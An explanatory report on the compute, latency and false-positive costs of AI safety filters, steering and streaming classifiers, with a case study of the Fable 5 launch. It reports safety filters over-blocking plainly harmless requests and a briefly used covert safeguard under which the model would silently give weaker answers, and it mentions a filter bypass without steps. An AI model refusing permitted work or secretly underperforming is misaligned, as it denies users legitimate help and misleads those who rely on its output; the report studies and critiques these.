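In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) train a small network instead of using a second language model. The network uses the main model's activations to estimate the chance that the answer will end safely. If a new token brings the estimate below a threshold, the system draws up to 39 alternatives and takes the first that passes. Each rejection discards one token instead of a whole answer. A token that passes adds almost no compute, because the main model has to process it anyway before writing the next one.

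On one set of prompts, the selective method raised the share of harmless answers from 76% to 93.5%, while controlled decoding reached 79.5% using the same safety estimates. Controlled decoding evaluates 40 candidates at every token, so it should need far more arithmetic, yet the two methods ran at similar speeds. Spare GPU capacity may explain this, in which case the selective method should have a clearer advantage on a busy server.

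Best-of-N can also use less compute if it stops early. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a statistical rule for stopping once further candidates are unlikely to change the choice. On a task unrelated to safety, the rule used 61.7% less GPU time than generating a fixed 512 candidates, and the check took less than 0.001% of the generation time. Comparing steering with a fixed *N* can therefore overstate how much compute steering saves.

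### When an expensive filter is worth its compute

Some commercial filters use a larger share of compute than Anthropic's 1%. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. An internal model called Safety Reasoner does this work. It reads a written policy together with the content, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. OpenAI also released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight version of the same approach, with either 120 or 20 billion parameters.

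If the other 84% of compute all goes to writing answers, *f* is 16 ÷ 84, or 19%, rather than 16%. Any steering method that added less than 19% would use less compute than filtering at every rejection rate.

Safety Reasoner uses much of its compute on reasoning, which it has to generate one token at a time. In return, OpenAI can change the policy without training a new classifier. OpenAI considers this approach most useful when a harm is new or changing, when the distinctions are too fine for a small classifier, when labeled examples are scarce, or when a good explanation matters more than speed.

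The gain in accuracy depends on the task. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which models had to apply several policies to the same text and get all of them right. Safety Reasoner did this 52.2% of the time, the two open models 46.3% and 43.6%, and the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking 43.2%. On ToxicChat, a public test of chatbot queries, the differences were small, and the 20-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 120-billion-parameter one. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform the open models.

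Heavy use of safety compute therefore makes the most sense around a launch. OpenAI often starts with strict policies and a lot of safety compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. Suppose a service uses a million GPU-hours a year to write answers. A filter that adds 19% uses about 3,700 GPU-hours a week, which may be acceptable while the rules are still changing. Over a year it uses 190,000, and by then the company may have enough examples to train a classifier that needs less compute.

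OpenAI also limits how much content Safety Reasoner processes. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers first select the relevant content and pass it to Safety Reasoner. For images and for the video generator Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time. These checks are probably easier to justify for video, because generating a video takes much more compute than writing a short text, so stopping one early saves more.

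Monitoring AI agents can add a similar share of compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new internal monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. That is about 17% of the combined total (20 ÷ 120), the same measure as the earlier 16%. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token, then pass suspicious activity to automated investigators that use more compute. The system covers training runs and evaluations in which models use tools, as well as other tool use by the Astra model, so the figure doesn't measure the compute needed to filter ordinary chats. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers and has not disclosed what share of its total compute it monitors.

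## Which design keeps people waiting: first token, streaming and slow cases

Two safety measures that use the same compute can make users wait for very different lengths of time, because a service can either show text as the model writes it or hold it back until a filter approves it.

The table uses the earlier invented example. The first token of a 500-token answer takes 0.4 seconds, each later token takes 20 milliseconds, and each filter check takes 0.1 seconds.

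| Design | First text appears | Answer complete |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in avoidance | 0.4 s | 10.4 s |
| Trained-in avoidance with 100 tokens of hidden reasoning | 2.4 s | 12.4 s |
| Filter on the whole answer | 10.5 s | 10.5 s |
| Filter on the whole answer, first attempt rejected | 21.0 s | 21.0 s |
| Filter on chunks of 50 tokens before release | 1.5 s | 10.5 s |
| Text released first, filter afterwards | 0.4 s | 10.4 s |
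| Steering that doubles the time per token | 0.4 s | 20.4 s |

The last row shows guided generation with a second model. Activation steering and the fastest grammar engines add so little time per token that their times nearly match those in the first row.

The best choice depends on whether a person or software receives the answer. Even at half speed, steering delivers 25 tokens, or about 19 words, per second. Someone who reads four words per second needs about a minute and a half for the whole answer, so they would hardly notice the slower writing, but they would notice the empty screen during the 10.5 seconds that the filter on the whole answer takes. Software that needs the complete answer before it can act gets it almost 10 seconds sooner with that filter than with steering.

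### Releasing text in chunks

Checking in chunks shortens the wait for the first text and adds little at the end. The model writes the 50th token after 0.4 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.38 seconds, and the first chunk appears after the check, at about 1.5 seconds. The model continues writing during each check, so the last chunk appears 0.1 seconds after the last token is written. If the model paused for each of the ten checks, the answer would take a second longer.

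*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) filters answers one sentence at a time. While the filter checks one sentence, the model writes the next into a hidden buffer, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. Pausing for 16 checks of 36 milliseconds each would add 576 milliseconds, but checking while the model writes adds only 36.

Overlapping checking with writing works only if a chunk takes less time to check than to write. In the example, a chunk of four tokens takes 0.08 seconds to write and 0.1 seconds to check, so the filter would fall further behind with each chunk, and the complete answer would take about 13 seconds.

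Larger chunks give the filter more context but delay the first text. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit for adding safety checks to AI applications, lets the operator choose the chunk size. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context. Chunks of 128 tokens reduce the delay but make it easier to miss a violation that spans two chunks. To limit this risk, the filter also rereads the 50 tokens before each chunk, so with chunks of 200 it reads up to 25% more tokens. At the example's speeds, the first text would appear after 3.0 seconds with chunks of 128 tokens, 4.5 seconds with 200 and 5.6 seconds with 256.

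Chunked release makes retrying awkward. If the fifth chunk fails, the user has already seen the first four, so the service has to cut the answer short, replace text on the screen, or have the model continue from the approved part. A service that holds the whole answer avoids this, and it can still check in chunks to save time. If the second chunk fails after about 2.5 seconds, the service can start again immediately and have a complete new answer after 13.0 seconds, instead of the 21.0 it would take if it checked only finished answers.

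### How much text gets out when the service releases it first

A service can avoid any added wait by showing each token immediately and checking it afterwards. If the answer turns out to be harmful, the user has then already seen some of the harmful text. The number of harmful tokens shown is

tokens from the start of the harm to the end of its chunk + (check time ÷ time per token, rounded up) − 1.

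The second part covers tokens that appear while the filter is still working, and follows a formula from *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026). Subtracting one assumes that the service can still stop a token due at the moment of the verdict. In the example, a check takes as long as writing five tokens, so four extra tokens appear.

| Chunk size | Harm starts at the end of a chunk | Average | Harm starts at the beginning of a chunk |
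|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 tokens | 5 | about 30 | 54 |
| 200 tokens | 5 | about 105 | 204 |

The averages assume that harm is equally likely to start anywhere in a chunk. All the figures assume that the filter recognizes the harm in the first chunk that contains it. If the filter needs another chunk of 50 tokens to recognize the harm, the user sees 50 more tokens.

Whether 54 tokens matter depends on the harm, because they are enough for an insult or someone's home address but not for a long set of technical instructions. For comparison, the software fault in Anthropic's prototype let out up to 128 tokens.

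OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes two modes in its Guardrails software for developers. The default mode shows nothing until every check has finished, and OpenAI recommends it where compliance is critical. In streaming mode, the checks on the prompt still run first, but the answer goes straight to the user while the output checks run. OpenAI warns that forbidden content may appear briefly and recommends this mode only for low-risk uses where speed matters.

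NeMo Guardrails has a similar option, called "stream_first". When a check fails, the toolkit sends an error message, and the developer's application has to deal with the text already on the screen. In NVIDIA's example, which uses chunks of 200 tokens, up to 204 harmful tokens, or about 150 words, could appear. In a separate test, NVIDIA found that throughput fell 13%, from 112.9 to 98.7 tokens per second, as it added more safeguards, but it did not break down the results by chunk size.

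### Classifiers that keep up with the model

If a filter can judge each token before the model writes the next, the service can hold every token until it passes and still stream the answer almost normally. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open safety classifiers whose streaming version labels each new token as safe, unsafe or controversial. The service first sends the prompt to the classifier and the main model at the same time, so a prompt check of 0.1 seconds would fit inside the example's 0.4-second wait for the first token.

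Kavumba and colleagues at the Japanese company SB Intuitions timed StreamGuard, their own set of token-level classifiers, on Nvidia H100 GPUs. Versions with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. The slowest would delay the first token in the example from 0.40 to 0.41 seconds.

Faster models leave the classifier less time to check each token. Llama3-8B-Instruct wrote a token every 9.8 milliseconds in the same tests, so the largest classifier used 97% of the available time. These figures are averages over 100 runs, and with a margin of only 3%, some decisions probably arrive late. This classifier also needs about as much arithmetic per token as the model it checks, even though it adds little delay. The 1-billion-parameter Llama version needs far less arithmetic and took 3.2 milliseconds.

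Speed helps only if the classifier can recognize harm in unfinished text. Qwen3Guard's streaming version is trained to find the point where an answer becomes unsafe. StreamGuard instead predicts how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be. For example, "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions, but most continuations would include them.

To create the training data, Kavumba and colleagues had four language models write four continuations of each partial answer. An existing classifier scored the 16 completed answers from 0 to 1, and the average became the training target. If 12 continuations score 1 and four score 0, the target is 0.75. StreamGuard uses its estimate to stop an answer, while guided generation needs the same kind of estimate to change the next token.

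The team tested the classifiers on 813 harmful answers, each marked at the sentence where the harm begins. An alarm counted as on time if it came before that sentence ended. The last column comes from a separate set of harmless answers that resemble harmful ones.

| Classifier with 8 billion parameters | On time | Late | Never | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
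| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, trained on the worst of the 16 scores | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |

Forecasting reduced misses without increasing false positives. Training on the worst continuation reduced misses further but increased false positives by 50%. The test provides little evidence about harm that emerges late, because the marked sentence was the first sentence in 91% of the answers.

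Yu and colleagues' results suggest that harmful content is harder to catch when it appears late in an answer. The next table shows the share of harmful answers that each classifier flagged within two sentences, and the share of safe answers it flagged at any point.

| Classifier | BeaverTails: harmful answers caught | BeaverTails: safe answers flagged | WildGuardTest: harmful answers caught | WildGuardTest: safe answers flagged |
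|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard (reads sentence by sentence) | 83.5% | 7.9% | 88.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream (token by token) | 76.6% | 10.8% | 52.8% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen (trained on whole answers) | 79.8% | 14.0% | 71.5% | 7.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (trained on whole answers) | 58.6% | 9.9% | 63.0% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (general-purpose model) | 77.9% | 24.6% | 39.4% | 16.3% |

Qwen3Guard's streaming version caught only about half of the harmful WildGuardTest answers within two sentences, but it caught 90% on time in Kavumba and colleagues' test. Timing results therefore depend heavily on where the harm tends to begin. SentGuard did best overall with a model of only 4 billion parameters, but its developers ran the comparison. Some harmful answers may also contain nothing recognizably harmful in their first two sentences.

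Repeated checks also give a filter more chances to raise a false alarm. In its tests of streaming filters, *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts an answer as unsafe if the filter triggers even once, which matches what a user would experience. Averaged over five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged 7.41% of safe answers. In a 16-sentence answer, an error rate of about 0.5% per check is enough to produce that figure if the errors are independent. Kavumba and colleagues reduce false alarms by blocking only after two unsafe verdicts in a row, which lets one more token through.

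### How long a check takes

The 0.1 seconds in the example is realistic for some filters and far too short for others. Much depends on whether the filter outputs a score or generates its verdict as text. A text verdict takes several decoding steps, and a reasoning model may generate hundreds of tokens before its verdict.

Arora (2025), in *An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard*, timed requests to a web service running the version of Qwen3Guard that writes its verdict. Each request took 1.02 seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A10G, and 1.39 seconds for the 4-billion-parameter model. The larger model took only 36% longer despite being almost seven times the size, so most of the time probably went to fixed overhead. StreamGuard's 0.6-billion-parameter version took 4.3 milliseconds per decision, about 1/240 as long as the Qwen3Guard model of the same size.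 The comparison is rough because StreamGuard ran on a faster GPU, had already processed the earlier text, and received no requests over a network.

Arora also found that if the service had shut down its idle server, the next request took 19 to 39 seconds while the server restarted. A filter with little traffic could therefore have a low average waiting time but a very high 99th percentile.

OpenAI published median and 95th-percentile latencies for a jailbreak check that sends the conversation to a language model. The table compares them with the other measurements.

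| Check | Typical time | Slow cases |
|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, one token | 2.4–9.5 ms (average) | not reported |
| SentGuard, one sentence | 36 ms (average) | not reported |
| Qwen3Guard with a written verdict, one request | 1.02–1.42 s (average) | standard deviation of 0.03–0.07 s |
| gpt-4.1-mini, one conversation | 1.54 s (median) | 2.09 s (95th percentile) |
| gpt-4.1, one conversation | 3.00 s (median) | 4.20 s (95th percentile) |
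| gpt-5, one conversation | 7.37 s (median) | 12.22 s (95th percentile) |

If the check has to finish before the main model starts, the first token in the example typically arrives after 1.9 seconds when gpt-4.1-mini does the check, 3.4 seconds with gpt-4.1 and 7.8 seconds with gpt-5. Running the check alongside the main model would shorten that wait. With gpt-4.1-mini, the service could show the first text after about 1.5 seconds and still finish at 10.4 seconds.

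Slower checks did not always catch more jailbreaks. OpenAI tested several models as jailbreak detectors on 4,000 conversations, half of them jailbreaks. At a false positive rate of 1%, gpt-4.1 caught every jailbreak, while gpt-5 took more than twice as long and caught 99.7%. The default model, gpt-4.1-mini, caught none at that rate, though its reported precision implies that it could catch 90% at a false positive rate of about 3%.

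Average times can't show how a filter performs under load. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, reports average times over 450 prompts, sent one at a time to models on NVIDIA B200-class GPUs. That sample is too small for a 99th percentile by Gaikwad's standard of 1,000, and sending one request at a time leaves out queues. The test also covered only prompts, although the delay from checking answers is harder to hide from the user.

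Decision models, a newer group of products, return a single decision with probabilities instead of a written verdict. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) list TypeSafe's Jev, which came first, and later versions from Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI. They warn that the default threshold of 0.50 often performs poorly, so an operator has to tune it for each task. In *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails*, Geada, Misiura and Cyril (2026) compare Jev with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency.

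Hardware can shorten the slow cases even more than the typical ones. NVIDIA (2026) tested its Groq 3 LPX chips with cybersecurity companies. For decisions by Gemma 4 31B, a large general-purpose model, median latency was 11 times lower than on the comparison hardware, and the 95th percentile was 26 times lower. On the LPX, the 95th percentile was within 2% of the median, which implies that on the other hardware it was about 2.4 times the median. For ModernBERT, a small encoder that can't generate text, latency was about 17 times lower on the LPX. NVIDIA sells the chips, and these ratios come from an AI-generated summary of its post. In the main text, NVIDIA claims speedups of up to 20 times.

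Encoders like ModernBERT can score text in a single pass, but Yu and colleagues think they understand it less well than modern LLMs do. A cascade can combine the two so that most users wait only for the encoder.

### How slow checks add up

Even rare delays affect many requests when each request depends on many checks. In *The Tail at Scale*, Dean and Barroso (2013) give the example of a server that usually responds in 10 milliseconds but takes a second for one request in 100. If a web page needs responses from 100 such servers, at least one is slow about 63% of the time. They observed the same effect in a Google service, where the 99th-percentile response time was 10 milliseconds for one server but 140 milliseconds for all of them. Waiting for only 95% of the responses would have cut that to 70 milliseconds, so the slowest 5% caused half of the delay.

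In the chunked example, each answer goes through ten checks. If one check in 100 takes a second instead of 0.1, about 9.6% of answers include at least one slow check. Usually the text pauses for 0.9 seconds, but the model keeps writing in the meantime, so the text catches up with the next chunk. The answer finishes late only if the last check is slow, which happens in 1% of answers.

AI agents can't catch up this way, because the software has to wait for each check before it runs a tool. NVIDIA expects tens or hundreds of checks in one agent session. A hundred checks in a row would take one second at 10 milliseconds each, but about two and a half minutes at gpt-4.1-mini's median time per check.

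Dean and Barroso's main remedy is the hedged request. If one server hasn't responded within the usual time, the system sends the same request to a second server and uses the first response it gets. In a Google test that read 1,000 values from 100 servers, sending a second request after 10 milliseconds cut the 99.9th-percentile response time from 1,800 to 74 milliseconds and added only 2% more requests. Waiting until the 95th-percentile response time to send the second request adds at most about 5% more requests. Hedging suits filters well because repeating a check uses far less compute than repeating an answer.

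Another of their remedies, leaving out results that arrive too late, doesn't suit filters. Google's search sometimes does this with advertisements or spelling corrections, but a service that skipped a late safety check would release unchecked text.

### When a second answer reaches the 99th percentile

Rejections can lengthen the longest waits much more than slow checks do, because a retry repeats the whole answer. Suppose every attempt takes 10.5 seconds. If the filter rejects 0.9% of first attempts, 99.1% of users get an answer after 10.5 seconds, so the 99th percentile is 10.5 seconds. If it rejects 1.1%, only 98.9% get an answer that quickly, and the 99th percentile rises to 21 seconds. The average is 10.6 seconds in both cases.

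When the rejection rate is above 1%, the 99th percentile waiting time includes a second full answer. The jump is less sharp in practice because answers vary in length, and two short answers can take less time than one long one. If all prompts have the same rejection rate, the 99th percentile includes a third answer when that rate exceeds 10%. At Anthropic's rate of 0.05%, retries would not affect the 99th or 99.9th percentile.

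If steering doubles the time per token, every user waits 20.4 seconds for the complete answer, about as long as the few users in the loop whose answers have to be restarted. But the steered model never starts over, so its slowest cases come only from long answers and busy servers.

Hard prompts make the loop's slowest waits much longer. In the earlier service where 1% of prompts fail 90% of the time, 0.12% of requests still have no answer after 20 attempts, so the 99.9th percentile wait is more than 210 seconds. Passing a blocked request to another model would end the loop sooner, but the switch also adds some waiting time.

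### What parallel attempts save

A service can also generate several answers at once and release the first that passes. If the filter rejects 2% of answers to every prompt, two parallel attempts both fail 0.04% of the time, so the 99th-percentile wait falls from 21 seconds to 10.5. But every request requires generating two answers, compared with an average of 1.02 for a loop that retries only after a rejection.

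As with hedged requests, the service can save compute by starting a second answer only when it seems necessary. Suppose the filter checks the first 100 tokens and flags 5% of answers as suspicious, though not yet bad enough to block. Starting a second answer for those adds at most 5% to generation. If the first answer fails at the end, the second is ready after 13.0 seconds, instead of 21.0 with an ordinary retry.

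With best-of-N, the user must wait for the longest of the N answers. If one answer in ten is longer than 1,000 tokens, 65% of best-of-10 requests include at least one that long and take more than 20 seconds at the example's speed.

Parallel attempts work best when failures are independent. Dean and Barroso make the same point about hedging, which helps only if the cause of a delay doesn't affect both servers. That rarely happens with servers, but two answers to one prompt often fail for the same reason. If the filter rejects 90% of answers to a prompt, the service would have to write 22 at once for a 90% chance that at least one passes.

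## What happens to harmless requests: blocked answers and weakened ones

Slow checks and retries delay an answer, but a filter can also block the answer to a harmless request by mistake. Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block more harmless requests than harmful ones.

Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 0.05% of harmless ones. The 0.05% rate is close to the refusal rate of Anthropic's production system. Out of ten million requests, 100 are harmful, and the filter blocks 95 of them along with about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of the blocked requests are harmful.

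Catching the other five harmful requests would barely change that share. Halving the false positive rate would raise it to 3.7%. For half of its blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly block only about 1 harmless request in 100,000. The share also depends on how common harmful requests are. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, 66% of the same filter's blocks would be correct.

A cascade like the one Anthropic uses makes a low false positive rate easier to reach. If the first stage escalates 5.5% of traffic, the second classifier checks 550,000 of the ten million requests and can wrongly block about 0.9% of those while keeping the overall rate at 0.05%.

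Even a rate this low adds up over a long session. If blocks are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 requests is

1 − 0.9995^100 ≈ 4.9%.

Conversely, if a session has a 5% chance of containing a block, the filter could be blocking 0.05% of requests in sessions of 100 requests, 0.26% in sessions of 20, or 5% in sessions of one.

### Claude Fable 5 at launch

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organizations, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra filters. These filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model). In Anthropic's own apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered any request the filters flagged, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback to Opus 4.8, but that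 most requests about biology and chemistry would trigger one.

Some of the blocked requests were plainly harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to Opus 4.8 the day after launch. SC Media collected complaints from security researchers, including Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who found that the filters rejected even a request to read a blog post, and Matt Suiche, who triggered them by asking for secure code.

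Independent testers triggered the filters far more often than the average user did. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected their results. The table adds two figures from Anthropic. One is for ordinary sessions, and the other, from the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, is for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line coding tasks.

| Where the filters ran | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
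|---|---|
| Ordinary use | under 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index | about 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9% of questions |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.9% of trials |
| Agents' Last Exam | about 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |

Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the filters blocked, the score was 93.18%, the second best of any model. When Vals AI counted every blocked question as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%, in 94th place, so Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered about 38% of the questions. These are exam questions, so presumably all the blocks were false positives. The same change in scoring lowered Vals AI's overall index of economically useful tasks only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

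Someone using Anthropic's app would get results close to the higher of the two GPQA scores, while a developer whose software gave up after each refusal would get the lower one.

Fallback hid the loss on GPQA because Opus 4.8 is also good at exam questions. The switch mattered more on harder tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. The filters interrupted a fifth of the trials but removed about 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8, because one flag sent the rest of a trial to Opus 4.8. The 70% is approximate, since with about 445 trials per model, chance could shift each score by a point or two. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, compared with 17.6% of those where Opus 4.8 took over, though the interrupted tasks may also have been harder.

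### A deliberate safety margin

Many of these false positives were intentional. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

In a related post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups:

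| Group | Examples | Intended treatment at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, stealing data | block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits | block |
| Low-risk dual use | finding flaws that other tools can already find | allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | debugging, secure coding, installing patches | allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The margin catches harmful requests that look almost harmless. It also limits jailbreaks, because an attacker who finds a small gap in the filter may get only answers from within the margin, which are of little use for an attack.

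Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wider margin raises the share of harmful requests caught from 95% to 99%, but also raises the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.5%. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, then in every ten million requests the filter catches four more harmful ones and blocks 45,000 more harmless ones, or about 11,000 for each extra catch. That may be justified to prevent a biological attack, especially if all 11,000 users still get an answer from a good model, but it would be absurd for a filter against mild insults.

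Anthropic defends the margin mainly by arguing that better filters would have taken longer to build. It estimates in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for them would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This argument is good for most users, who got a better model sooner and rarely encountered the filters, but much weaker for biologists, who mostly got answers from Opus 4.8.

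### How the filters changed after launch

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June, when the US government placed export controls on it. Amazon researchers had found a technique that bypassed the filters and led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time.

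Access returned on 1 July, but the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. If those findings are right, the classifier added very little protection while giving programmers more false positives.

The next change, on 7 August, made the biology filter more precise. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, asked experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Better training data can reduce both kinds of error, unlike a change of threshold. In Anthropic's tests, fallbacks on biology requests fell by about 85%. This mainly helped people with questions about health or schoolwork, and health professionals with clinical tasks. Requests about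 virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, which by then went to the newer Claude Opus 5.

The 85% reduction covers all biology fallbacks, including justified ones, so the drop in false positives could be larger. Suppose 10 of every 100 fallbacks at launch were justified and the new classifier still triggers those 10. If 15 fallbacks remain, 5 are mistakes, down from 90, a drop of 94%. Because the 85% is a relative reduction, it also doesn't show how often biology users still get a fallback.

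A third improvement came with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, its cybersecurity filters produce 60% fewer false positives, and users of the coding tool Claude Code can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction comes from a new rule that lets people use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code. If, say, 40 of every 100 earlier interventions had been for such searches, allowing them would account for two thirds of the reduction, even if the classifier had become no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

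Other evidence suggests that the classifier did become more accurate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a test on real cybersecurity traffic, in which a language model picked out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's filters blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but still more than Opus 5's. In a separate test, an automated attacker could make up to 400 calls per task and return to an earlier point after a block. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5 did, so reducing false positives did not clearly weaken protection.

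Anthropic defines "false positive" more narrowly than this report has so far, counting only blocks that the classifier isn't meant to make. When a virologist asks a legitimate question and gets a fallback, that doesn't count as a false positive because the filter worked as intended, even though the request was harmless. A company can therefore report fewer false positives while many professionals still can't use the model for their work.

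False positives may also drive away customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. One founder's account can't establish how common this reaction was.

### The safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, meant to stop competitors from using it to develop frontier language models. It applied to work such as building systems to train a large model or designing AI chips. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original system card, which Anthropic has since revised. Under that version, Fable 5 would give a weaker answer to these requests without telling the user, instead of refusing or falling back to another model.

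The system card listed three ways to weaken an answer: modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights that a server could apply only to selected requests. The service would still have to recognize the relevant requests, as a filter does, but it would then weaken the answer instead of blocking it.

Such weakening is hard to control. Anthropic reports that early prototypes led to repeated reasoning failures and signs of distress in the model. The version it released did not increase signs of distress.

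Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The share could be much higher for those organizations. If they made up 0.1% of all organizations and sent an average amount of traffic each, the safeguard would weaken about 30% of their requests. If they each sent ten times the average, it would weaken about 3%.

### Why Anthropic hid it, and why it changed course

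Anthropic said it hid the safeguard to reduce false positives. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company said a hidden one can cover a narrower range of requests.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. As with self-assessment, attackers learn less when they can't see which attempts failed. Visible blocks give them that feedback, so the operator has to compensate by blocking similar requests too, including many harmless ones. With a hidden safeguard, the operator needs to block fewer of these similar requests.

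Critics objected most strongly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less capable without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". He found the visible filters frustrating but accepted Anthropic's right to use them, and he asked why AI research requests weren't visibly filtered too.

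Critics also feared that hidden weakening would prevent academics from testing the model properly, Understanding AI reports. Vals AI could publish scores with and without fallback because its testers could see which questions the filters had refused. If the service had weakened some answers without telling users, the testers would have had only one score and no way to correct it.

Other objections concerned competition. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering others from doing the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy would strengthen the view that companies use AI safety to justify monopolies. These objections also apply to a visible block. Willison welcomed the end of secrecy but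 wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

The policy lasted about a day. Anthropic apologized and announced late on 10 June that it would make the safeguard visible, and it revised the system card on 11 June. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as those about cybersecurity and biology did, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, which fits its original argument that a visible safeguard has to cover more requests.

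### Why a visible block is easier to correct

The dispute is over whether a few hidden errors are better than a larger number of visible ones. Anthropic considered how many requests the safeguard would affect, while its critics also considered everyone who would have to wonder whether it had affected them.

Suppose a model normally gives poor answers to 5% of difficult engineering questions, and to all of them when the safeguard weakens it. If the safeguard affects 0.03% of a user's requests, it causes about 0.6% of the poor answers that user sees. If it affects 30% of an organization's requests, it causes about 90% of the poor answers the organization sees. Neither the user nor the organization can tell from a particular answer whether the model made an ordinary mistake or the service caused it.

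A user notices a visible block after one request, but detecting hidden weakening takes a careful experiment. If weakening lowered the share of good answers from 95% to 80%, a tester would need about 75 graded answers from each of the normal and weakened models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The tester would also need access to a version known to be unweakened, which the public did not have.

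Users can report a mistaken block, and the operator can then fix it. By 11 June, Fable 5 was answering "What is protein?" normally. If the service had quietly given a worse answer, the user might have blamed the model or not noticed. The operator could still count how often it intervened, but would receive few complaints to help it find the mistakes.

A service can also send a blocked request to a weaker model without telling the user, though, and it can tell users when it steers an answer. Even when a service gives notice, users can easily miss it. Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had produced it.

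Steering is still harder to disclose usefully. A block is a single event, but guided generation may slightly change the probabilities of every token in every answer. The service could report the total change as a KL divergence, but the user couldn't tell from that number what the answer left out.

### How often trained models refuse harmless requests

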